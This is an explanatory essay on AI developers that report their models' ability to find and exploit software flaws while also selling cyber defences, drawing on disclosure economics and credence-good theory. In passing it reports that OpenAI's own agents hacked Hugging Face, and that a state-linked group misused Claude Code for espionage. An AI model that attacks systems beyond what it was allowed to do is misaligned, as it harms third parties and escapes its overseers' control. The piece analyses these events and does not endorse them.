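# Conflicts of interest when AI developers report attack capabilities and sell cyber defences

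## What do AI developers sell in security, and what do they say about attacks?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build AI models that can find flaws in software and turn some of them into working attacks. All three publish findings about how well their models do this, and they also sell, or give to selected users, models and tools that protect software against the same kind of attack. A hospital or bank deciding how much to spend on defence therefore learns about the danger partly from companies that hope to supply its defences.

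Such a position is usually called a conflict of interest. It arises when others rely on the judgement of a person or firm that has a private stake in the conclusion. Examples include auditors paid by the companies they audit and doctors who own shares in the clinic to which they refer patients.

### One flaw, from discovery to patch

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that someone could use to make it do what its owner did not intend. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's progress report on its scheme for giving defenders the model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a flaw that the model found in wolfSSL. Anthropic had released the model only to selected organisations. wolfSSL is a free library of cryptographic code that billions of devices use for secure connections. Its jobs include checking certificates, the digital documents by which a website proves its identity. The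 flaw would let an attacker forge certificates and put up a fake bank site that looked entirely genuine.

The model both found the mistake and built an exploit, a working method of using it. These are separate skills, and a model can be good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them. Until wolfSSL's developers had a fix, or patch, the flaw was a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maker cannot yet repair, usually because the maker does not know about it.

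The flaw is now publicly listed as CVE-2026-5194. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a shared catalogue of identifiers that helps people confirm they are discussing the same flaw. Flaws also receive a CVSS score, which rates severity from 0 to 10. Scores of 7 or more count as high and scores of 9 or more as critical, terms that AI developers use repeatedly in their announcements. The finder or the software's maker often assigns the first score, so the party announcing a flaw may also have rated its severity.

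Anthropic follows coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker first and the public later, after a fix or a deadline. Its policy is to publish 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner. The delay after a patch is meant to give users time to install it. When Anthropic described the wolfSSL case in May 2026, it held back its full technical analysis even though a patch already existed.

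### The products

Anthropic's most widely available security product is Claude Security, which scans a customer's code for flaws and proposes fixes. It comes with Claude Enterprise, the company's subscription for large organisations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic announces Claude Security public beta to find and fix software vulnerabilities* (2026). The public beta opened in the same month as the much-discussed announcement of Mythos Preview. However, CRN's *Anthropic Launches Claude Security* points out that the product does not run on Mythos. Anthropic says that generally available models cannot find the most sophisticated flaws that Mythos Preview can find, or exploit them as effectively.

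Anthropic gives outside organisations access to Mythos-class models through Project Glasswing. The programme started with about 50 partners, and Anthropic added about 150 more in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026) reports that by November the programme gave vetted users capabilities that Anthropic's public models might block.

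OpenAI sells different levels of access to its models for security work. Ordinary models refuse many requests from legitimate security testers, because an attacker might ask for the same thing. In February, the company began to relax those limits for verified users under a scheme announced in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Its security programme is now called Daybreak, and has a Blue tier for general defensive work and a Red tier for specially trained Cyber models. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 per cent of advanced security requests in OpenAI's own test, against 2.0 per cent for the general model GPT-5.6 Sol on the Blue tier.

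OpenAI charges $12.50 per million input tokens (fragments of words) for its security model GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to its price page, *GPT-5.6 Cyber*. That is two and a half times the rate for the general-purpose GPT-5.5. The model's successor, GPT-6 Cyber, costs $20, according to *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026), an entry in the software directory TrustList. OpenAI also previewed a code scanner, Codex Security, in March, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*.

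Some of the security work is free for the people it helps. In Patch the Planet, OpenAI's models look for flaws in open-source software, and engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits check the findings and help volunteer maintainers fix the flaws. OpenAI funds the programme, according to HackerOne's *Patch the Planet*. HackerOne, which runs reward schemes for finding bugs, is itself a partner in the programme.

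Google entered much of this market by buying Mandiant, which investigates break-ins and tracks attackers, and Wiz, which maps the weak points in a customer's cloud systems. It now sells both in a package with its Gemini models and CodeMender, an agent that finds flaws and writes patches. *Introducing Google AI Threat Defense to help you outpace the adversary* (deSouza, 2026) presented the package in May. Selected customers could try CodeMender on its own from July, but only for testing, as TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* reported. Google reserves its strongest security models for governments and vetted partners. Applicants contact their Google Cloud account team, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, so requests for restricted access start with the staff who manage the commercial relationship.

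| Company | Product or programme | What it does | Access and price, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Security | Scans code and proposes fixes | Public beta from 30 April; part of the Claude Enterprise subscription |
| Anthropic | Mythos-class models, through Project Glasswing | Find and exploit flaws at the highest level Anthropic offers | Selected organisations, from April |
| OpenAI | Codex Security | Scans code, tests the findings and proposes fixes | Preview from March; part of the Daybreak range |
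| OpenAI | Trusted Access for Cyber | Relaxes limits on security work for verified users | From February; users now apply through Daybreak |
| OpenAI | Cyber models: GPT-5.4 (April), GPT-5.5 (June), GPT-5.6 (August), GPT-6 (November) | Research flaws and build exploits, with fewer refusals | Approved customers. Per million tokens, GPT-5.6 Cyber costs $12.50 in and $75 out; TrustList gives $20 and $100 for GPT-6 Cyber |
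| OpenAI | Patch the Planet | Finds and repairs flaws in open-source software | From June; OpenAI pays |
| Google | Big Sleep | Hunts for unknown flaws | Google runs this research agent itself |
| Google | CodeMender | Finds flaws, tests them and writes patches | Preview from 21 July; no list price |
| Google | Gemini security models, through the Fairwind Program | Find and patch flaws | Governments and vetted partners, from September |
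| Google | Mandiant and Wiz | Investigate break-ins; map cloud risks | Commercial services, also on sale within AI Threat Defense |

### The money at stake

Anthropic disclosed its finances in October 2026 in an S-1, the filing a company must make in the United States before it sells shares to the public. Its revenue for the first six months of the year was $16.3 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*. That total covers everything Anthropic sells, so it gives only an upper limit on security revenue, which is probably far lower. OpenAI and Google do not appear to publish a figure for AI security revenue. OpenAI should list on the stock market next year, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, and may disclose one then.

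Gartner, a research firm that sells advice to technology buyers and vendors, expects worldwide spending on AI cybersecurity to reach $51.3 billion in 2026, nearly double the $25.9 billion of 2025, as Shao reported. Google agreed to pay about $5.4 billion for Mandiant in 2022 and $32 billion for Wiz in 2025. OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Dali Rajic, who joined in August, is now responsible for its drive to sell security products to businesses, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to unveil GPT-6 Cyber model*. The company has also promised $1 billion to subsidise the use of its security products by critical services. The subsidy is paid in credits for OpenAI's own products, so it helps defenders who could not otherwise pay and also builds a customer base.

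AI developers' commercial interest in reporting attack capabilities extends beyond security sales. Investors and customers who read that a model is dangerously good at hacking also learn that it is good at reading and writing code, which is much of what these companies sell. For a company about to offer shares, that impression could be worth more than any security scanner it sells.

### Five ways of reporting attack capability

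A capability claim is a developer's public statement about how well its model finds or exploits security flaws. These claims, and the accounts of real attacks that support them, come in five forms.

- System cards are the documents in which developers report tests of a model's abilities and risks. They do not always arrive with the product. OpenAI began offering GPT-5.6-Cyber on 10 August 2026 and promised the system card for "a later date". With GPT-6 Cyber the card was ready on launch day, and in the announcement, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the link to it sits beside a link for joining Daybreak.
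- Research posts give test scores and the developer's reading of them. In OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), scores on capture-the-flag challenges, which are staged hacking puzzles, rose from 27 per cent in August 2025 to 76 per cent in November with a newer model. Google put Gemini 4 Carbon ahead of its rivals on vulnerability benchmarks, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model*. Warnings about thresholds belong here too: OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the top level on its own scale, the day after reaching that conclusion.
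- Counts of flaws found turn ability into a single number. OpenAI says that researchers using GPT-6 Cyber found 81 unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser and built exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on many servers.
- Misuse reports describe what attackers did with a developer's model. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group with possible links to the Chinese state had used its programming tool, Claude Code, for espionage, and that it had interrupted the campaign, as Parameter recounted.
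- Incident notices cover harm that a developer's own systems caused. OpenAI was still investigating how its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, when it launched GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

Counts of flaws need care because they depend on the stage at which the flaws are counted. By late May 2026, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 to be real and 1,094 to be high or critical. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. It also projected that nearly 3,900 of the flaws already flagged would prove high or critical, which assumes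 that the assessed flaws resemble the rest.

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the whole sequence. But the same update gave only a few examples and no such breakdown for its most prominent figure, more than ten thousand high or critical flaws in the software of Glasswing partners. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reported "hundreds" of bugs from the project's opening week, but also counted 64 proposed code changes and 51 filed issues across 19 projects. Those two counts are smaller, and outsiders can look up the changes and issues that are public.

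### What the conflict is

AI developers often warn about attacks in the same announcements that promote their security products. In the post that introduced AI Threat Defense, deSouza, president of security products at Google Cloud, warned that attacks which used to take weeks can now take hours or days. In August, OpenAI warned that defenders had less and less time to prepare, then described the two Daybreak tiers. In *Claude Security is now in public beta* (2026), Anthropic predicted that the next generation of models would be particularly effective at exploiting flaws on their own. All three warnings may well be accurate.

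The conflict of interest matters here because the reporter gains from the reader's alarm and the reader cannot check the report. Either alone would be much less of a problem. Buyers will soon catch a seller who exaggerates something they can test, and a reporter with nothing to sell has less reason to exaggerate.

OpenAI's August post contains some claims that outsiders can check and others that they cannot yet check. The company said that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found a serious flaw in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Readers need not rely on OpenAI's word for this, because Google, a competitor, accepted the report and fixed the flaw, which is now listed as CVE-2026-15903. OpenAI also reported three critical vulnerabilities in "a popular database" and more than 400 in an operating system kernel, without naming either product. It had a good reason to withhold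 the names, since identifying unpatched software could help attackers. But this practice, known as coordinated disclosure, also means that outsiders may have to wait some months for the patches and identifiers they need to tell whether the claims are sound or inflated.

None of this is evidence that anyone lied, because an honest company can have the same conflict of interest as a dishonest one. OpenAI and Anthropic have also disclosed results that did nothing to help sales, which suggests some candour. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialist model it was launching, did worse than the general GPT-5.6 Sol on an internal test of finding flaws and writing them up. Anthropic's figures show that more than a third of the assessed flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical were not confirmed at that severity.

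The best-known accusation of bad faith came from a competitor. In April 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accused Anthropic of selling through fear over Mythos Preview, in effect announcing a bomb in order to sell the bomb shelter. OpenAI sells a rival product, GPT-5.4-Cyber. It released the model that same month and planned to extend access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI stood to gain if customers distrusted Anthropic's warning, and Anthropic stood to gain if they believed it. Most of those customers had no access to Mythos Preview, so they could not check the warning themselves. Altman's stake does not make his charge wrong, and specialists disagreed about how much Mythos Preview could do.

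## Who gains from keeping a software flaw secret or publishing it?

Publishing a software flaw helps users see what to protect, but it also helps attackers exploit the flaw. Secrecy withholds that help from attackers until one of them finds the flaw independently. It also benefits the software's maker, which avoids embarrassment and can take longer to fix the flaw. In the early 2000s, some people who found flaws published them immediately to force makers to act, while a few new firms had begun to buy information about flaws and sell warnings about them. Economists then tried to work out who gained from each practice.

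### How a deadline changes the maker's choice

In their influential paper *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008), Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu model a software maker that learns of a flaw and decides how long to spend on the patch, while a public body decides how long to keep the flaw secret. The public body they had in mind was CERT, the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes finders' reports to software makers and later warns the public.

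In simplified notation, the maker picks the patch date that gives the lowest value of

V = C(τ) + λ · L(τ, T)

where

- V is the total cost to the maker;
- τ (tau) is the number of days the maker takes to produce a patch;
- T is the number of days until the public body publishes the flaw;
- C(τ) is the cost of developing the patch, which falls as the maker takes longer, because hurrying is expensive;
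- L(τ, T) is what customers lose to attacks while they have no patch;
- λ (lambda) is the share of those losses that comes back to the maker, for example through lost sales. It lies between 0 and 1.

The cost to society, S = C(τ) + L(τ, T), includes all of the customers' losses. A maker that bears only part of these losses has too little reason to hurry, so it patches later than is best for society.

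An invented example shows how a deadline can affect this. Suppose a patch costs $36 million divided by the number of days spent on it, so a 60-day patch costs $600,000. While the flaw is secret, attackers who find it on their own cost customers an expected $10,000 a day. Once the flaw is public, customers without a patch lose $90,000 a day. The maker bears a quarter of these losses.

| When the flaw becomes public | Patch ready | Cost of patch | Customers' losses | Cost to society |
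|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only when a patch exists | Day 120 | $0.3m | $1.2m | $1.5m |
| After 60 days | Day 60 | $0.6m | $0.6m | $1.2m |
| After 30 days | Day 40 | $0.9m | $1.2m | $2.1m |
| Immediately | Day 40 | $0.9m | $3.6m | $4.5m |

With no deadline, the maker takes 120 days, when another day would save it $2,500 in development and cost it $2,500 as its share of customers' losses. Under a 60-day deadline it would still like more time, but each day late would cost it $22,500 and save it less than $10,000, so it finishes on day 60. That is the best result any deadline can produce with these numbers.

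Publishing the flaw immediately gets it patched three times as fast as setting no deadline, but costs society three times as much. The 30-day deadline also does more harm than good, because the software maker misses it by ten days, which costs customers $900,000. A deadline works best when the threat of publication is enough to get the flaw patched in time.

Arora, Telang and Xu reach the same general conclusion with a more realistic account of how attackers find flaws. They also show that giving the maker longer does not always produce a better patch. If there is a workaround, such as switching off the faulty feature, the public body can set a shorter deadline because some users can protect themselves before the patch arrives. But earlier publication harms users who cannot apply the workaround, and total losses can rise.

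The example assumes that losses stop when the patch appears, but many users install patches late or never. Jay Pil Choi, Chaim Fershtman and Neil Gandal start from that fact in *Network Security: Vulnerabilities and Disclosure Policy* (2010). They consider a maker that discovers a flaw in software it has already sold and could keep quiet about it. Announcing an update protects the customers who install it, but attackers can study the update to find the flaw and attack everyone else.

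A software maker has the strongest reason to disclose a flaw when most customers will install the update and attackers would probably have found the flaw anyway. When few customers will install the update and attackers are unlikely to find the flaw, keeping it secret may be both more profitable for the maker and safer for users. A law that required disclosure in every case could therefore do harm, but a maker that prefers secrecy is a poor judge of whether secrecy is safer for users in its own case.

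### A firm that buys flaws and sells protection

Neither of these models includes anyone who sells protection. Kannan and Telang (2005) added such a seller in *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?*, using the example of iDefense, a firm that paid people who found flaws and warned its subscribers about them. They compared a monopoly of this kind with CERT, which paid finders nothing and warned everyone.

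The firm first sets a reward for finders and a subscription fee. A well-meaning finder and a hacker then race to discover a single flaw, and each decides how much effort to make. Two quantities govern the race. γ (gamma) is the chance that either of them finds the flaw without trying, and M measures how expensive effort is. Users differ in how much they would lose in an attack. A user subscribes if

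(loss in an attack) × K > subscription fee

where K is the probability that the subscription prevents an attack.

The firm can raise K, the chance that a subscription is useful, by leaking the flaws it buys. Suppose that the finder has a 50 per cent chance of discovering a flaw and the hacker has a 20 per cent chance. If the firm shares the flaw only with its subscribers, a subscription is useful only when the hacker would have found the same flaw later. Both find it 10 per cent of the time, and the finder is first in half of those cases, so K is 5 per cent. But if the firm protects its subscribers and then leaks the flaw, hackers can use every flaw it buys to attack everyone else. K is then the probability that the finder discovers the flaw first, whether or not the hacker would have found it later, which is 45 per cent. Leaking therefore makes subscriptions nine times as valuable without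 improving the firm's product.

The most profitable fee rises in proportion to K. Kannan and Telang's formulas also imply that the firm sells to only a third of users, whether or not it leaks. The other two-thirds have too little to lose for the fee to be worth paying.

Kannan and Telang plot their results for M = 6 and users whose possible losses range from 0 to 100. With those values and γ = 0, their formulas give the following totals in arbitrary units.

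| Arrangement | Losses from attacks | Subscription fees | Total borne by users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public body that pays no rewards | 13.9 | 0 | 13.9 |
| Firm that leaks | 11.9 | 7.1 | 19.0 |
| Firm that does not leak | 12.6 | 0.3 | 12.9 |
| Public body that pays rewards | 8.4 | 0 | 8.4 |

Total damage from attacks is lower with the leaking firm than with the unpaid public body. The firm's rewards encourage the finder to search more, so the hacker is less likely to find the flaw first and searches less. But the benefit goes to the firm, because users pay far more in subscription fees than they save from the reduction in attacks.

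For users who do not subscribe, the chance of being attacked rises from 42 to 69 per cent. Even the user with the most to lose, who does subscribe, ends up slightly worse off than with no firm. The firm makes a profit of about 3.3 if it leaks and only 0.2 if it does not, so a rule against leaking would remove almost all of its profit. The public body that pays rewards does best, even after counting the 2.4 that the rewards cost taxpayers.

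These rankings depend on γ and M. When γ is zero, the leaking firm always leaves users worse off than the unpaid public body if M is above about 4.3. Below that, it sometimes does better, but it loses this advantage once γ is high enough. The firm that does not leak is better for users than the unpaid public body only when γ is low (below about 12 per cent in the example). Above that level, volunteers report enough flaws for free that the firm mainly adds a fee. Paying public rewards also loses its advantage at high γ, because the reports would arrive anyway.

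Kannan and Telang's most questionable assumption is that leaking has no consequences for the firm. They said that such a firm faced no legal liability at the time, and their model included no competitors. But subscribers might leave a firm that they caught leaking, and people who find flaws might sell them elsewhere. Kannan and Telang did not claim that iDefense had leaked anything.

However, they pointed to a common belief that security firms scare the market to increase demand. Firms could do this without a leak, because people decide whether to subscribe based on what they believe K to be. An AI developer that publishes an alarming capability claim could raise demand in the same way, whether or not the claim is true.

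### What happened when researchers looked at real flaws

Fairly good evidence supports the prediction that software makers patch a flaw sooner when it is published. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, combined records from CERT and SecurityFocus, another source of published flaws. Disclosure made makers 137 per cent more likely to patch, and immediate publication brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Makers also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source developers were quicker than makers of closed software.

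Software makers responded more slowly to flaws that CERT had not handled. Arora and colleagues suggest that CERT's contacts and analysis may have helped, in which case pressure is only part of why disclosure works. Some of the 29 days could also reflect differences between the flaws that finders published immediately and those they held back.

A faster patch is worth having only if publication does not cause more damage in the meantime. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) studied attacks on honeypots, which are decoy computers set up to attract attackers. Attacks on secret flaws increased slowly until publication and then fell rapidly. When a patch was the first public sign of a flaw, attacks jumped on its release and then gradually declined. This fits the concern in Choi, Fershtman and Gandal's model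 that releasing a patch can put users who are slow to install it in danger.

The main test of markets for flaws is *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?* (Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey, 2008), which examined 2.4 billion alerts of attempted attacks on real companies in 2006 and 2007. A security system raises an alert when it detects traffic that matches the known pattern, or signature, of an attack. During those two years, 345 of the 13,249 flaws in the US National Vulnerability Database came through iDefense or its competitor, the Zero Day Initiative. The researchers could match 1,252 flaws to signatures, and attackers had exploited 153 of them.

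If the buyers had been leaking flaws, one might expect attackers to exploit those flaws sooner and more often. Ransbotham and his co-authors found no sign of this:

- Over the whole period, there was no significant difference in whether attackers exploited a flaw.
- In the first week after publication, the estimated rate of exploitation was 73 per cent lower for flaws that had come through a market. This is weak evidence, because attackers exploited only 39 flaws in the sample that early, and the result was significant only at the 10 per cent level.
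- Flaws from the markets produced about 28 per cent fewer alerts, a firmer result that rests on 343 flaws.

The journal version, *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?* (Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey, 2012), is more favourable to the markets. It reports that they reduce the risk of exploitation as well as the number of attempts.

Even so, the study is only an indirect test of Kannan and Telang's argument. Its data came from clients of SecureWorks, which sells security services and employed one of the three authors. The theory predicts harm mainly to people who do not pay for protection, but every client in the data was paying for some. The flaws the markets bought also differed in kind from those reported elsewhere. The researchers adjusted for many of these differences but may have missed others.

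When a signature for detecting attacks on a flaw was already available at the flaw's publication, attackers exploited the flaw at about 2.4 times the usual rate. The signatures may have accidentally leaked how the flaws worked, because attackers could take apart the security products that contained them. Or security firms may have written signatures first for the flaws they expected attackers to use.

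### When finding flaws becomes cheap

All of this work predates AI models that can find flaws in bulk. Mosk (2026) points out in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* that the older theory takes the probability of discovery as given. AI can now change that probability for both defenders and attackers.

Kannan and Telang assume that discovery is fairly difficult. Their model covers a single software flaw, and M must stay high enough to keep each side's chance of finding it below 100 per cent. In the example above, M cannot go lower than about 3.7, so their formulas do not apply to a world in which almost anyone can find the flaw easily. The model does suggest that, as discovery gets easier and γ rises, selling warnings to subscribers becomes harder to justify, even for an honest firm, because finders would report many of the same flaws without payment.

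Secrecy can also affect who finds a flaw first. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, study makers who hide how a whole system works, rather than a single known flaw. Hiding the system makes it harder to examine. Malicious hackers usually have more to gain from a flaw, so they are more willing to make the effort, while well-meaning hackers go to open systems instead. Attackers are therefore more likely to find a flaw first in a closed system than in an open one. This does not settle how soon to publish a known flaw, but it suggests that AI tools that make searching easier could help makers of closed software, provided that well-meaning researchers have access to them too.

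Who gains from keeping a known flaw secret or publishing it depends mainly on the chance of independent rediscovery, meaning that an attacker finds the same flaw without help. Little public evidence shows how AI has changed that chance, but it could be much higher than before if attackers use similar models on the same code.

In the deadline example, rediscovery determines how much customers lose each day while a flaw is secret. If that daily loss rises from $10,000 to $40,000, the best deadline falls from 60 days to 40. If it reaches $90,000, secrecy protects nobody and early publication adds no further loss. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* similarly finds, using a game-theory model of makers, users and a hacker, that disclosure can be the best policy only when the hacker can search for zero-days cheaply.

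That would favour shorter deadlines if makers could keep up. But a maker may now receive hundreds of reports at once, whereas the older models cover only one flaw at a time. Suppose the resulting queue quadruples the cost of producing a patch by any given date. The maker in the example would then miss the 60-day deadline by 20 days, and society's cost would be $4.2 million, compared with $3.0 million with no deadline. The best deadline would now be 120 days.

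Cheaper discovery can therefore favour a shorter or longer deadline, depending on which effect is stronger. In the example, if a secret flaw costs $40,000 a day and patches become four times as expensive, the best deadline is 80 days. Most disclosure policies set fixed periods, which cannot adjust to either change.

The evidence on patching capacity is mixed so far. Mosk found that large technology firms with early access to Claude Mythos Preview repaired reported flaws as quickly as before, but these firms have large security teams. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and by late May maintainers had patched only about one in seven of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Many of those reports must have been recent, so the low share does not prove that maintainers were overwhelmed.

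A backlog of repairs also creates demand for tools that write patches, such as Claude Security and CodeMender. An AI developer could therefore profit from sending software makers more reports than they can handle. OpenAI's Patch the Planet addresses part of this problem by offering maintainers free help with repairs.

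## What should we expect when one firm measures a danger and sells the protection?

A developer's claims about its model's attack capabilities are harder to check than a report of a single software flaw, which the software maker can check by examining the code. When a developer announces that its model can break into well-defended systems, a hospital has to judge how soon attackers will have similar models, whether they will target hospitals and whether the developer's product would stop them. The hospital will learn little from experience, because if it buys the product and suffers no break-in, the product may have prevented one or nobody may have tried.

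### The mechanic who diagnoses and repairs

A service is a credence good if its buyers cannot tell, even afterwards, whether they needed it. Darby and Karni introduced the idea in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), with repairs as a typical example. Most goods are easier to judge. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, gives the examples of clothes, which shoppers can inspect before paying, and wine, which they can judge by drinking it.

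Suppose that a car breaks down, a mechanic replaces the engine and the car runs again. It might have run just as well after a small adjustment, but the owner has no way to know. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, distinguish three ways in which the mechanic could cheat:

- Overtreatment: the mechanic replaces an engine that only needed adjusting.
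- Overcharging: the mechanic adjusts the engine and bills for a new one.
- Undertreatment: the mechanic adjusts an engine that needed replacing.

A car owner soon notices undertreatment because the car still does not work, and can catch overcharging by asking for the old parts back. Overtreatment is the hardest of the three to detect. A security firm overtreats when it sells protection to a customer who faces little danger.

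Ignorant customers do not always get cheated, however. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, mechanics post their prices in advance and customers know what each repair costs the garage. Cheating then disappears under these conditions:

- All customers have the same chance of a serious fault and value a working car equally.
- A customer who accepts a diagnosis stays with the same mechanic for the repair.
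- The customer can verify which repair the mechanic made, or can hold the mechanic liable if it was inadequate.

In an invented example, an adjustment costs a garage $100, a new engine costs it $900, and three in four broken cars need only the adjustment. If the garage makes more profit on engines, customers expect it to replace every engine. That wastes $800 on three cars in four, or $600 per car on average, so customers will pay less for the service. Even a monopolist would choose equal margins, because a garage that earns the same profit on both jobs has no reason to lie and can keep some of the $600 saved per car.

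A flat fee has the same effect when customers cannot see which repair they received but can hold the garage liable if the car still fails, because the mechanic bears the cost of any unnecessary work.

AI developers are in a different position from this garage, which sells a repair whatever it finds. A developer usually gives its capability report away and earns its money on other products. If it reports that the danger is slight, some readers will buy no protection, and the developer will earn nothing from them on protection, whatever margins it sets. Liability does not solve this problem either. Although customers can complain when a product fails to stop a break-in, they cannot complain about paying to prevent one that was never going to happen.

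Customers also differ in how much they know. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors may have other reasons to avoid surgery, but we would expect this gap if patients who can judge a diagnosis are harder to oversell. Likewise, a bank with its own security researchers is better able than a small hospital to judge how much protection it needs.

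The obvious remedy is to separate diagnosis from sale, as many countries do with doctors and pharmacies, but one firm can often do both jobs more cheaply. Darby and Karni observed that it is easier to repair a transmission while it is open than to put it back together and take the car elsewhere. An AI developer has a similar advantage in testing its own model, because it already has the model, the computing power and the staff who know how to get the best performance from it. Outsiders also need the developer's permission to test a restricted model.

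### What happened when doctors could not profit from the prescription

A field experiment in Beijing measured how much a financial stake can change an expert's advice. Hospitals there paid doctors a share of the sales they generated at the hospital pharmacy. Currie and colleagues sent in actors who all described the symptoms of a viral sore throat, which does not call for antibiotics. Some said they would buy any medicine from an outside pharmacy, so the doctor would earn nothing from the prescription. *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research* reports that the share of visits ending with an antibiotic fell from 85 to 14 per cent when the doctor had no financial incentive.

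This is strong evidence because the patients described the same illness and the difference is so large. But a patient who plans to buy elsewhere may also have seemed better informed or more suspicious, which could account for part of the fall. The doctors were also giving private advice that nobody was likely to review. AI developers publish their claims, and competitors, journalists and security researchers read them, so a similar incentive probably has a smaller effect. The study also doesn't show whether the doctors were sincere, and some may have persuaded themselves that antibiotics were a sensible precaution.

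### Persuading a rational buyer with honest results

A seller can profit from measuring the danger without lying or hiding anything. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor who chooses which investigation to run and must report the full outcome to a judge. The same numbers apply to a developer and a hospital.

The hospital initially puts the probability that the danger from AI attacks is severe at 0.3. It will buy protection if that probability reaches 0.5. The developer chooses a test, tells the hospital exactly how the test works and honestly reports whether it raised an alarm.

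Imagine 100 situations that look the same to the hospital. The danger is severe in 30 of them and mild in 70. A perfectly accurate test raises the alarm in the 30 severe cases, so the developer makes 30 sales. But the developer can choose a test that raises the alarm in all 30 severe cases and also in 30 of the 70 mild ones. The hospital now hears 60 alarms, and half of them are true. By Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to revise a belief after new evidence,

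P(severe | alarm) = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

This is just enough to make the hospital buy, so the chance of a sale has risen from 0.3 to 0.6.

| Test | Alarms in 100 cases | Belief after an alarm | Sales | Correct decisions by the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | None | Stays at 0.30 | 0 | 70 |
| Perfectly accurate | 30 | 1.00 | 30 | 100 |
| Developer's best choice | 60 | 0.50 | 60 | 70 |
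| False alarm in half of mild cases | 65 | 0.46 | 0 | 70 |

The hospital knows that the developer designed the test to sell protection, and it still acts rationally by buying it. Yet it makes the right decision in 70 cases out of 100, the same number as without the test, so the developer gets all the benefit. The developer cannot add many more false alarms, though, because the hospital would stop responding to them.

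If the hospital starts out unconvinced, the developer's highest possible chance of a sale is the hospital's initial belief divided by the belief at which it buys. If frightening news about AI raises the initial belief from 0.3 to 0.4, the chance of a sale rises from 60 to 80 per cent. If the initial belief stays at 0.3 but the hospital buys only at a probability of 0.75, the chance falls to 40 per cent and the developer can raise false alarms in only 10 of the 70 mild cases, so sceptical buyers get more informative tests.

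For a capability report, designing the test means making choices such as these:

- which software the model attacks, and whether it is old and neglected or recently hardened;
- whether the usual defences are switched on;
- how many attempts the model gets, and how much computing power and expert help;
- whether a crash counts as success or only full control of the machine;
- who rates the severity of a flaw, and at what stage the developer counts it.

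The last of these can change a headline considerably. Outside reviewers confirmed fewer than two-thirds of the high or critical ratings they checked for Claude Mythos Preview, yet the counts before and after review were both honest.

Developers may have good reasons to use a test that raises too many alarms. Missing a severe danger could do far more harm than a false alarm, so a cautious developer with nothing to sell might choose the same design. Using such a test is therefore weak evidence of a commercial motive. The evidence is stronger if the developer describes the results as though the test were accurate.

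Unlike many readers of capability reports, the hospital in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example knows how the test works. If it wrongly believed that the test was perfectly accurate, the developer could use one that always reported a danger and sell protection every time. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, cites earlier recommendations that developers publish their methods as well as their results, including how they prompted and fine-tuned the model. These details also matter for tests of hacking.

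### When silence counts against a seller

The hospital's developer had to report every result, but most sellers can keep quiet about a bad one. Economists have an optimistic theory that buyers can work out how good each product is anyway. Suppose that several firms sell security scanners of different quality, and each can prove how good its own scanner is. The firm with the best scanner publishes its results. Buyers then know that every silent firm has something worse, so they lower their estimate of the rest. The second-best firm now gains by publishing too, and the same reasoning applies to each firm below it. Only the worst firm has no reason to publish, and buyers can infer from its silence that its scanner is the worst.

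Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a version of this result for a salesman who may withhold facts but may not misstate them. Sanford Grossman had made essentially the same argument, which holds only if buyers know when a seller is withholding something.

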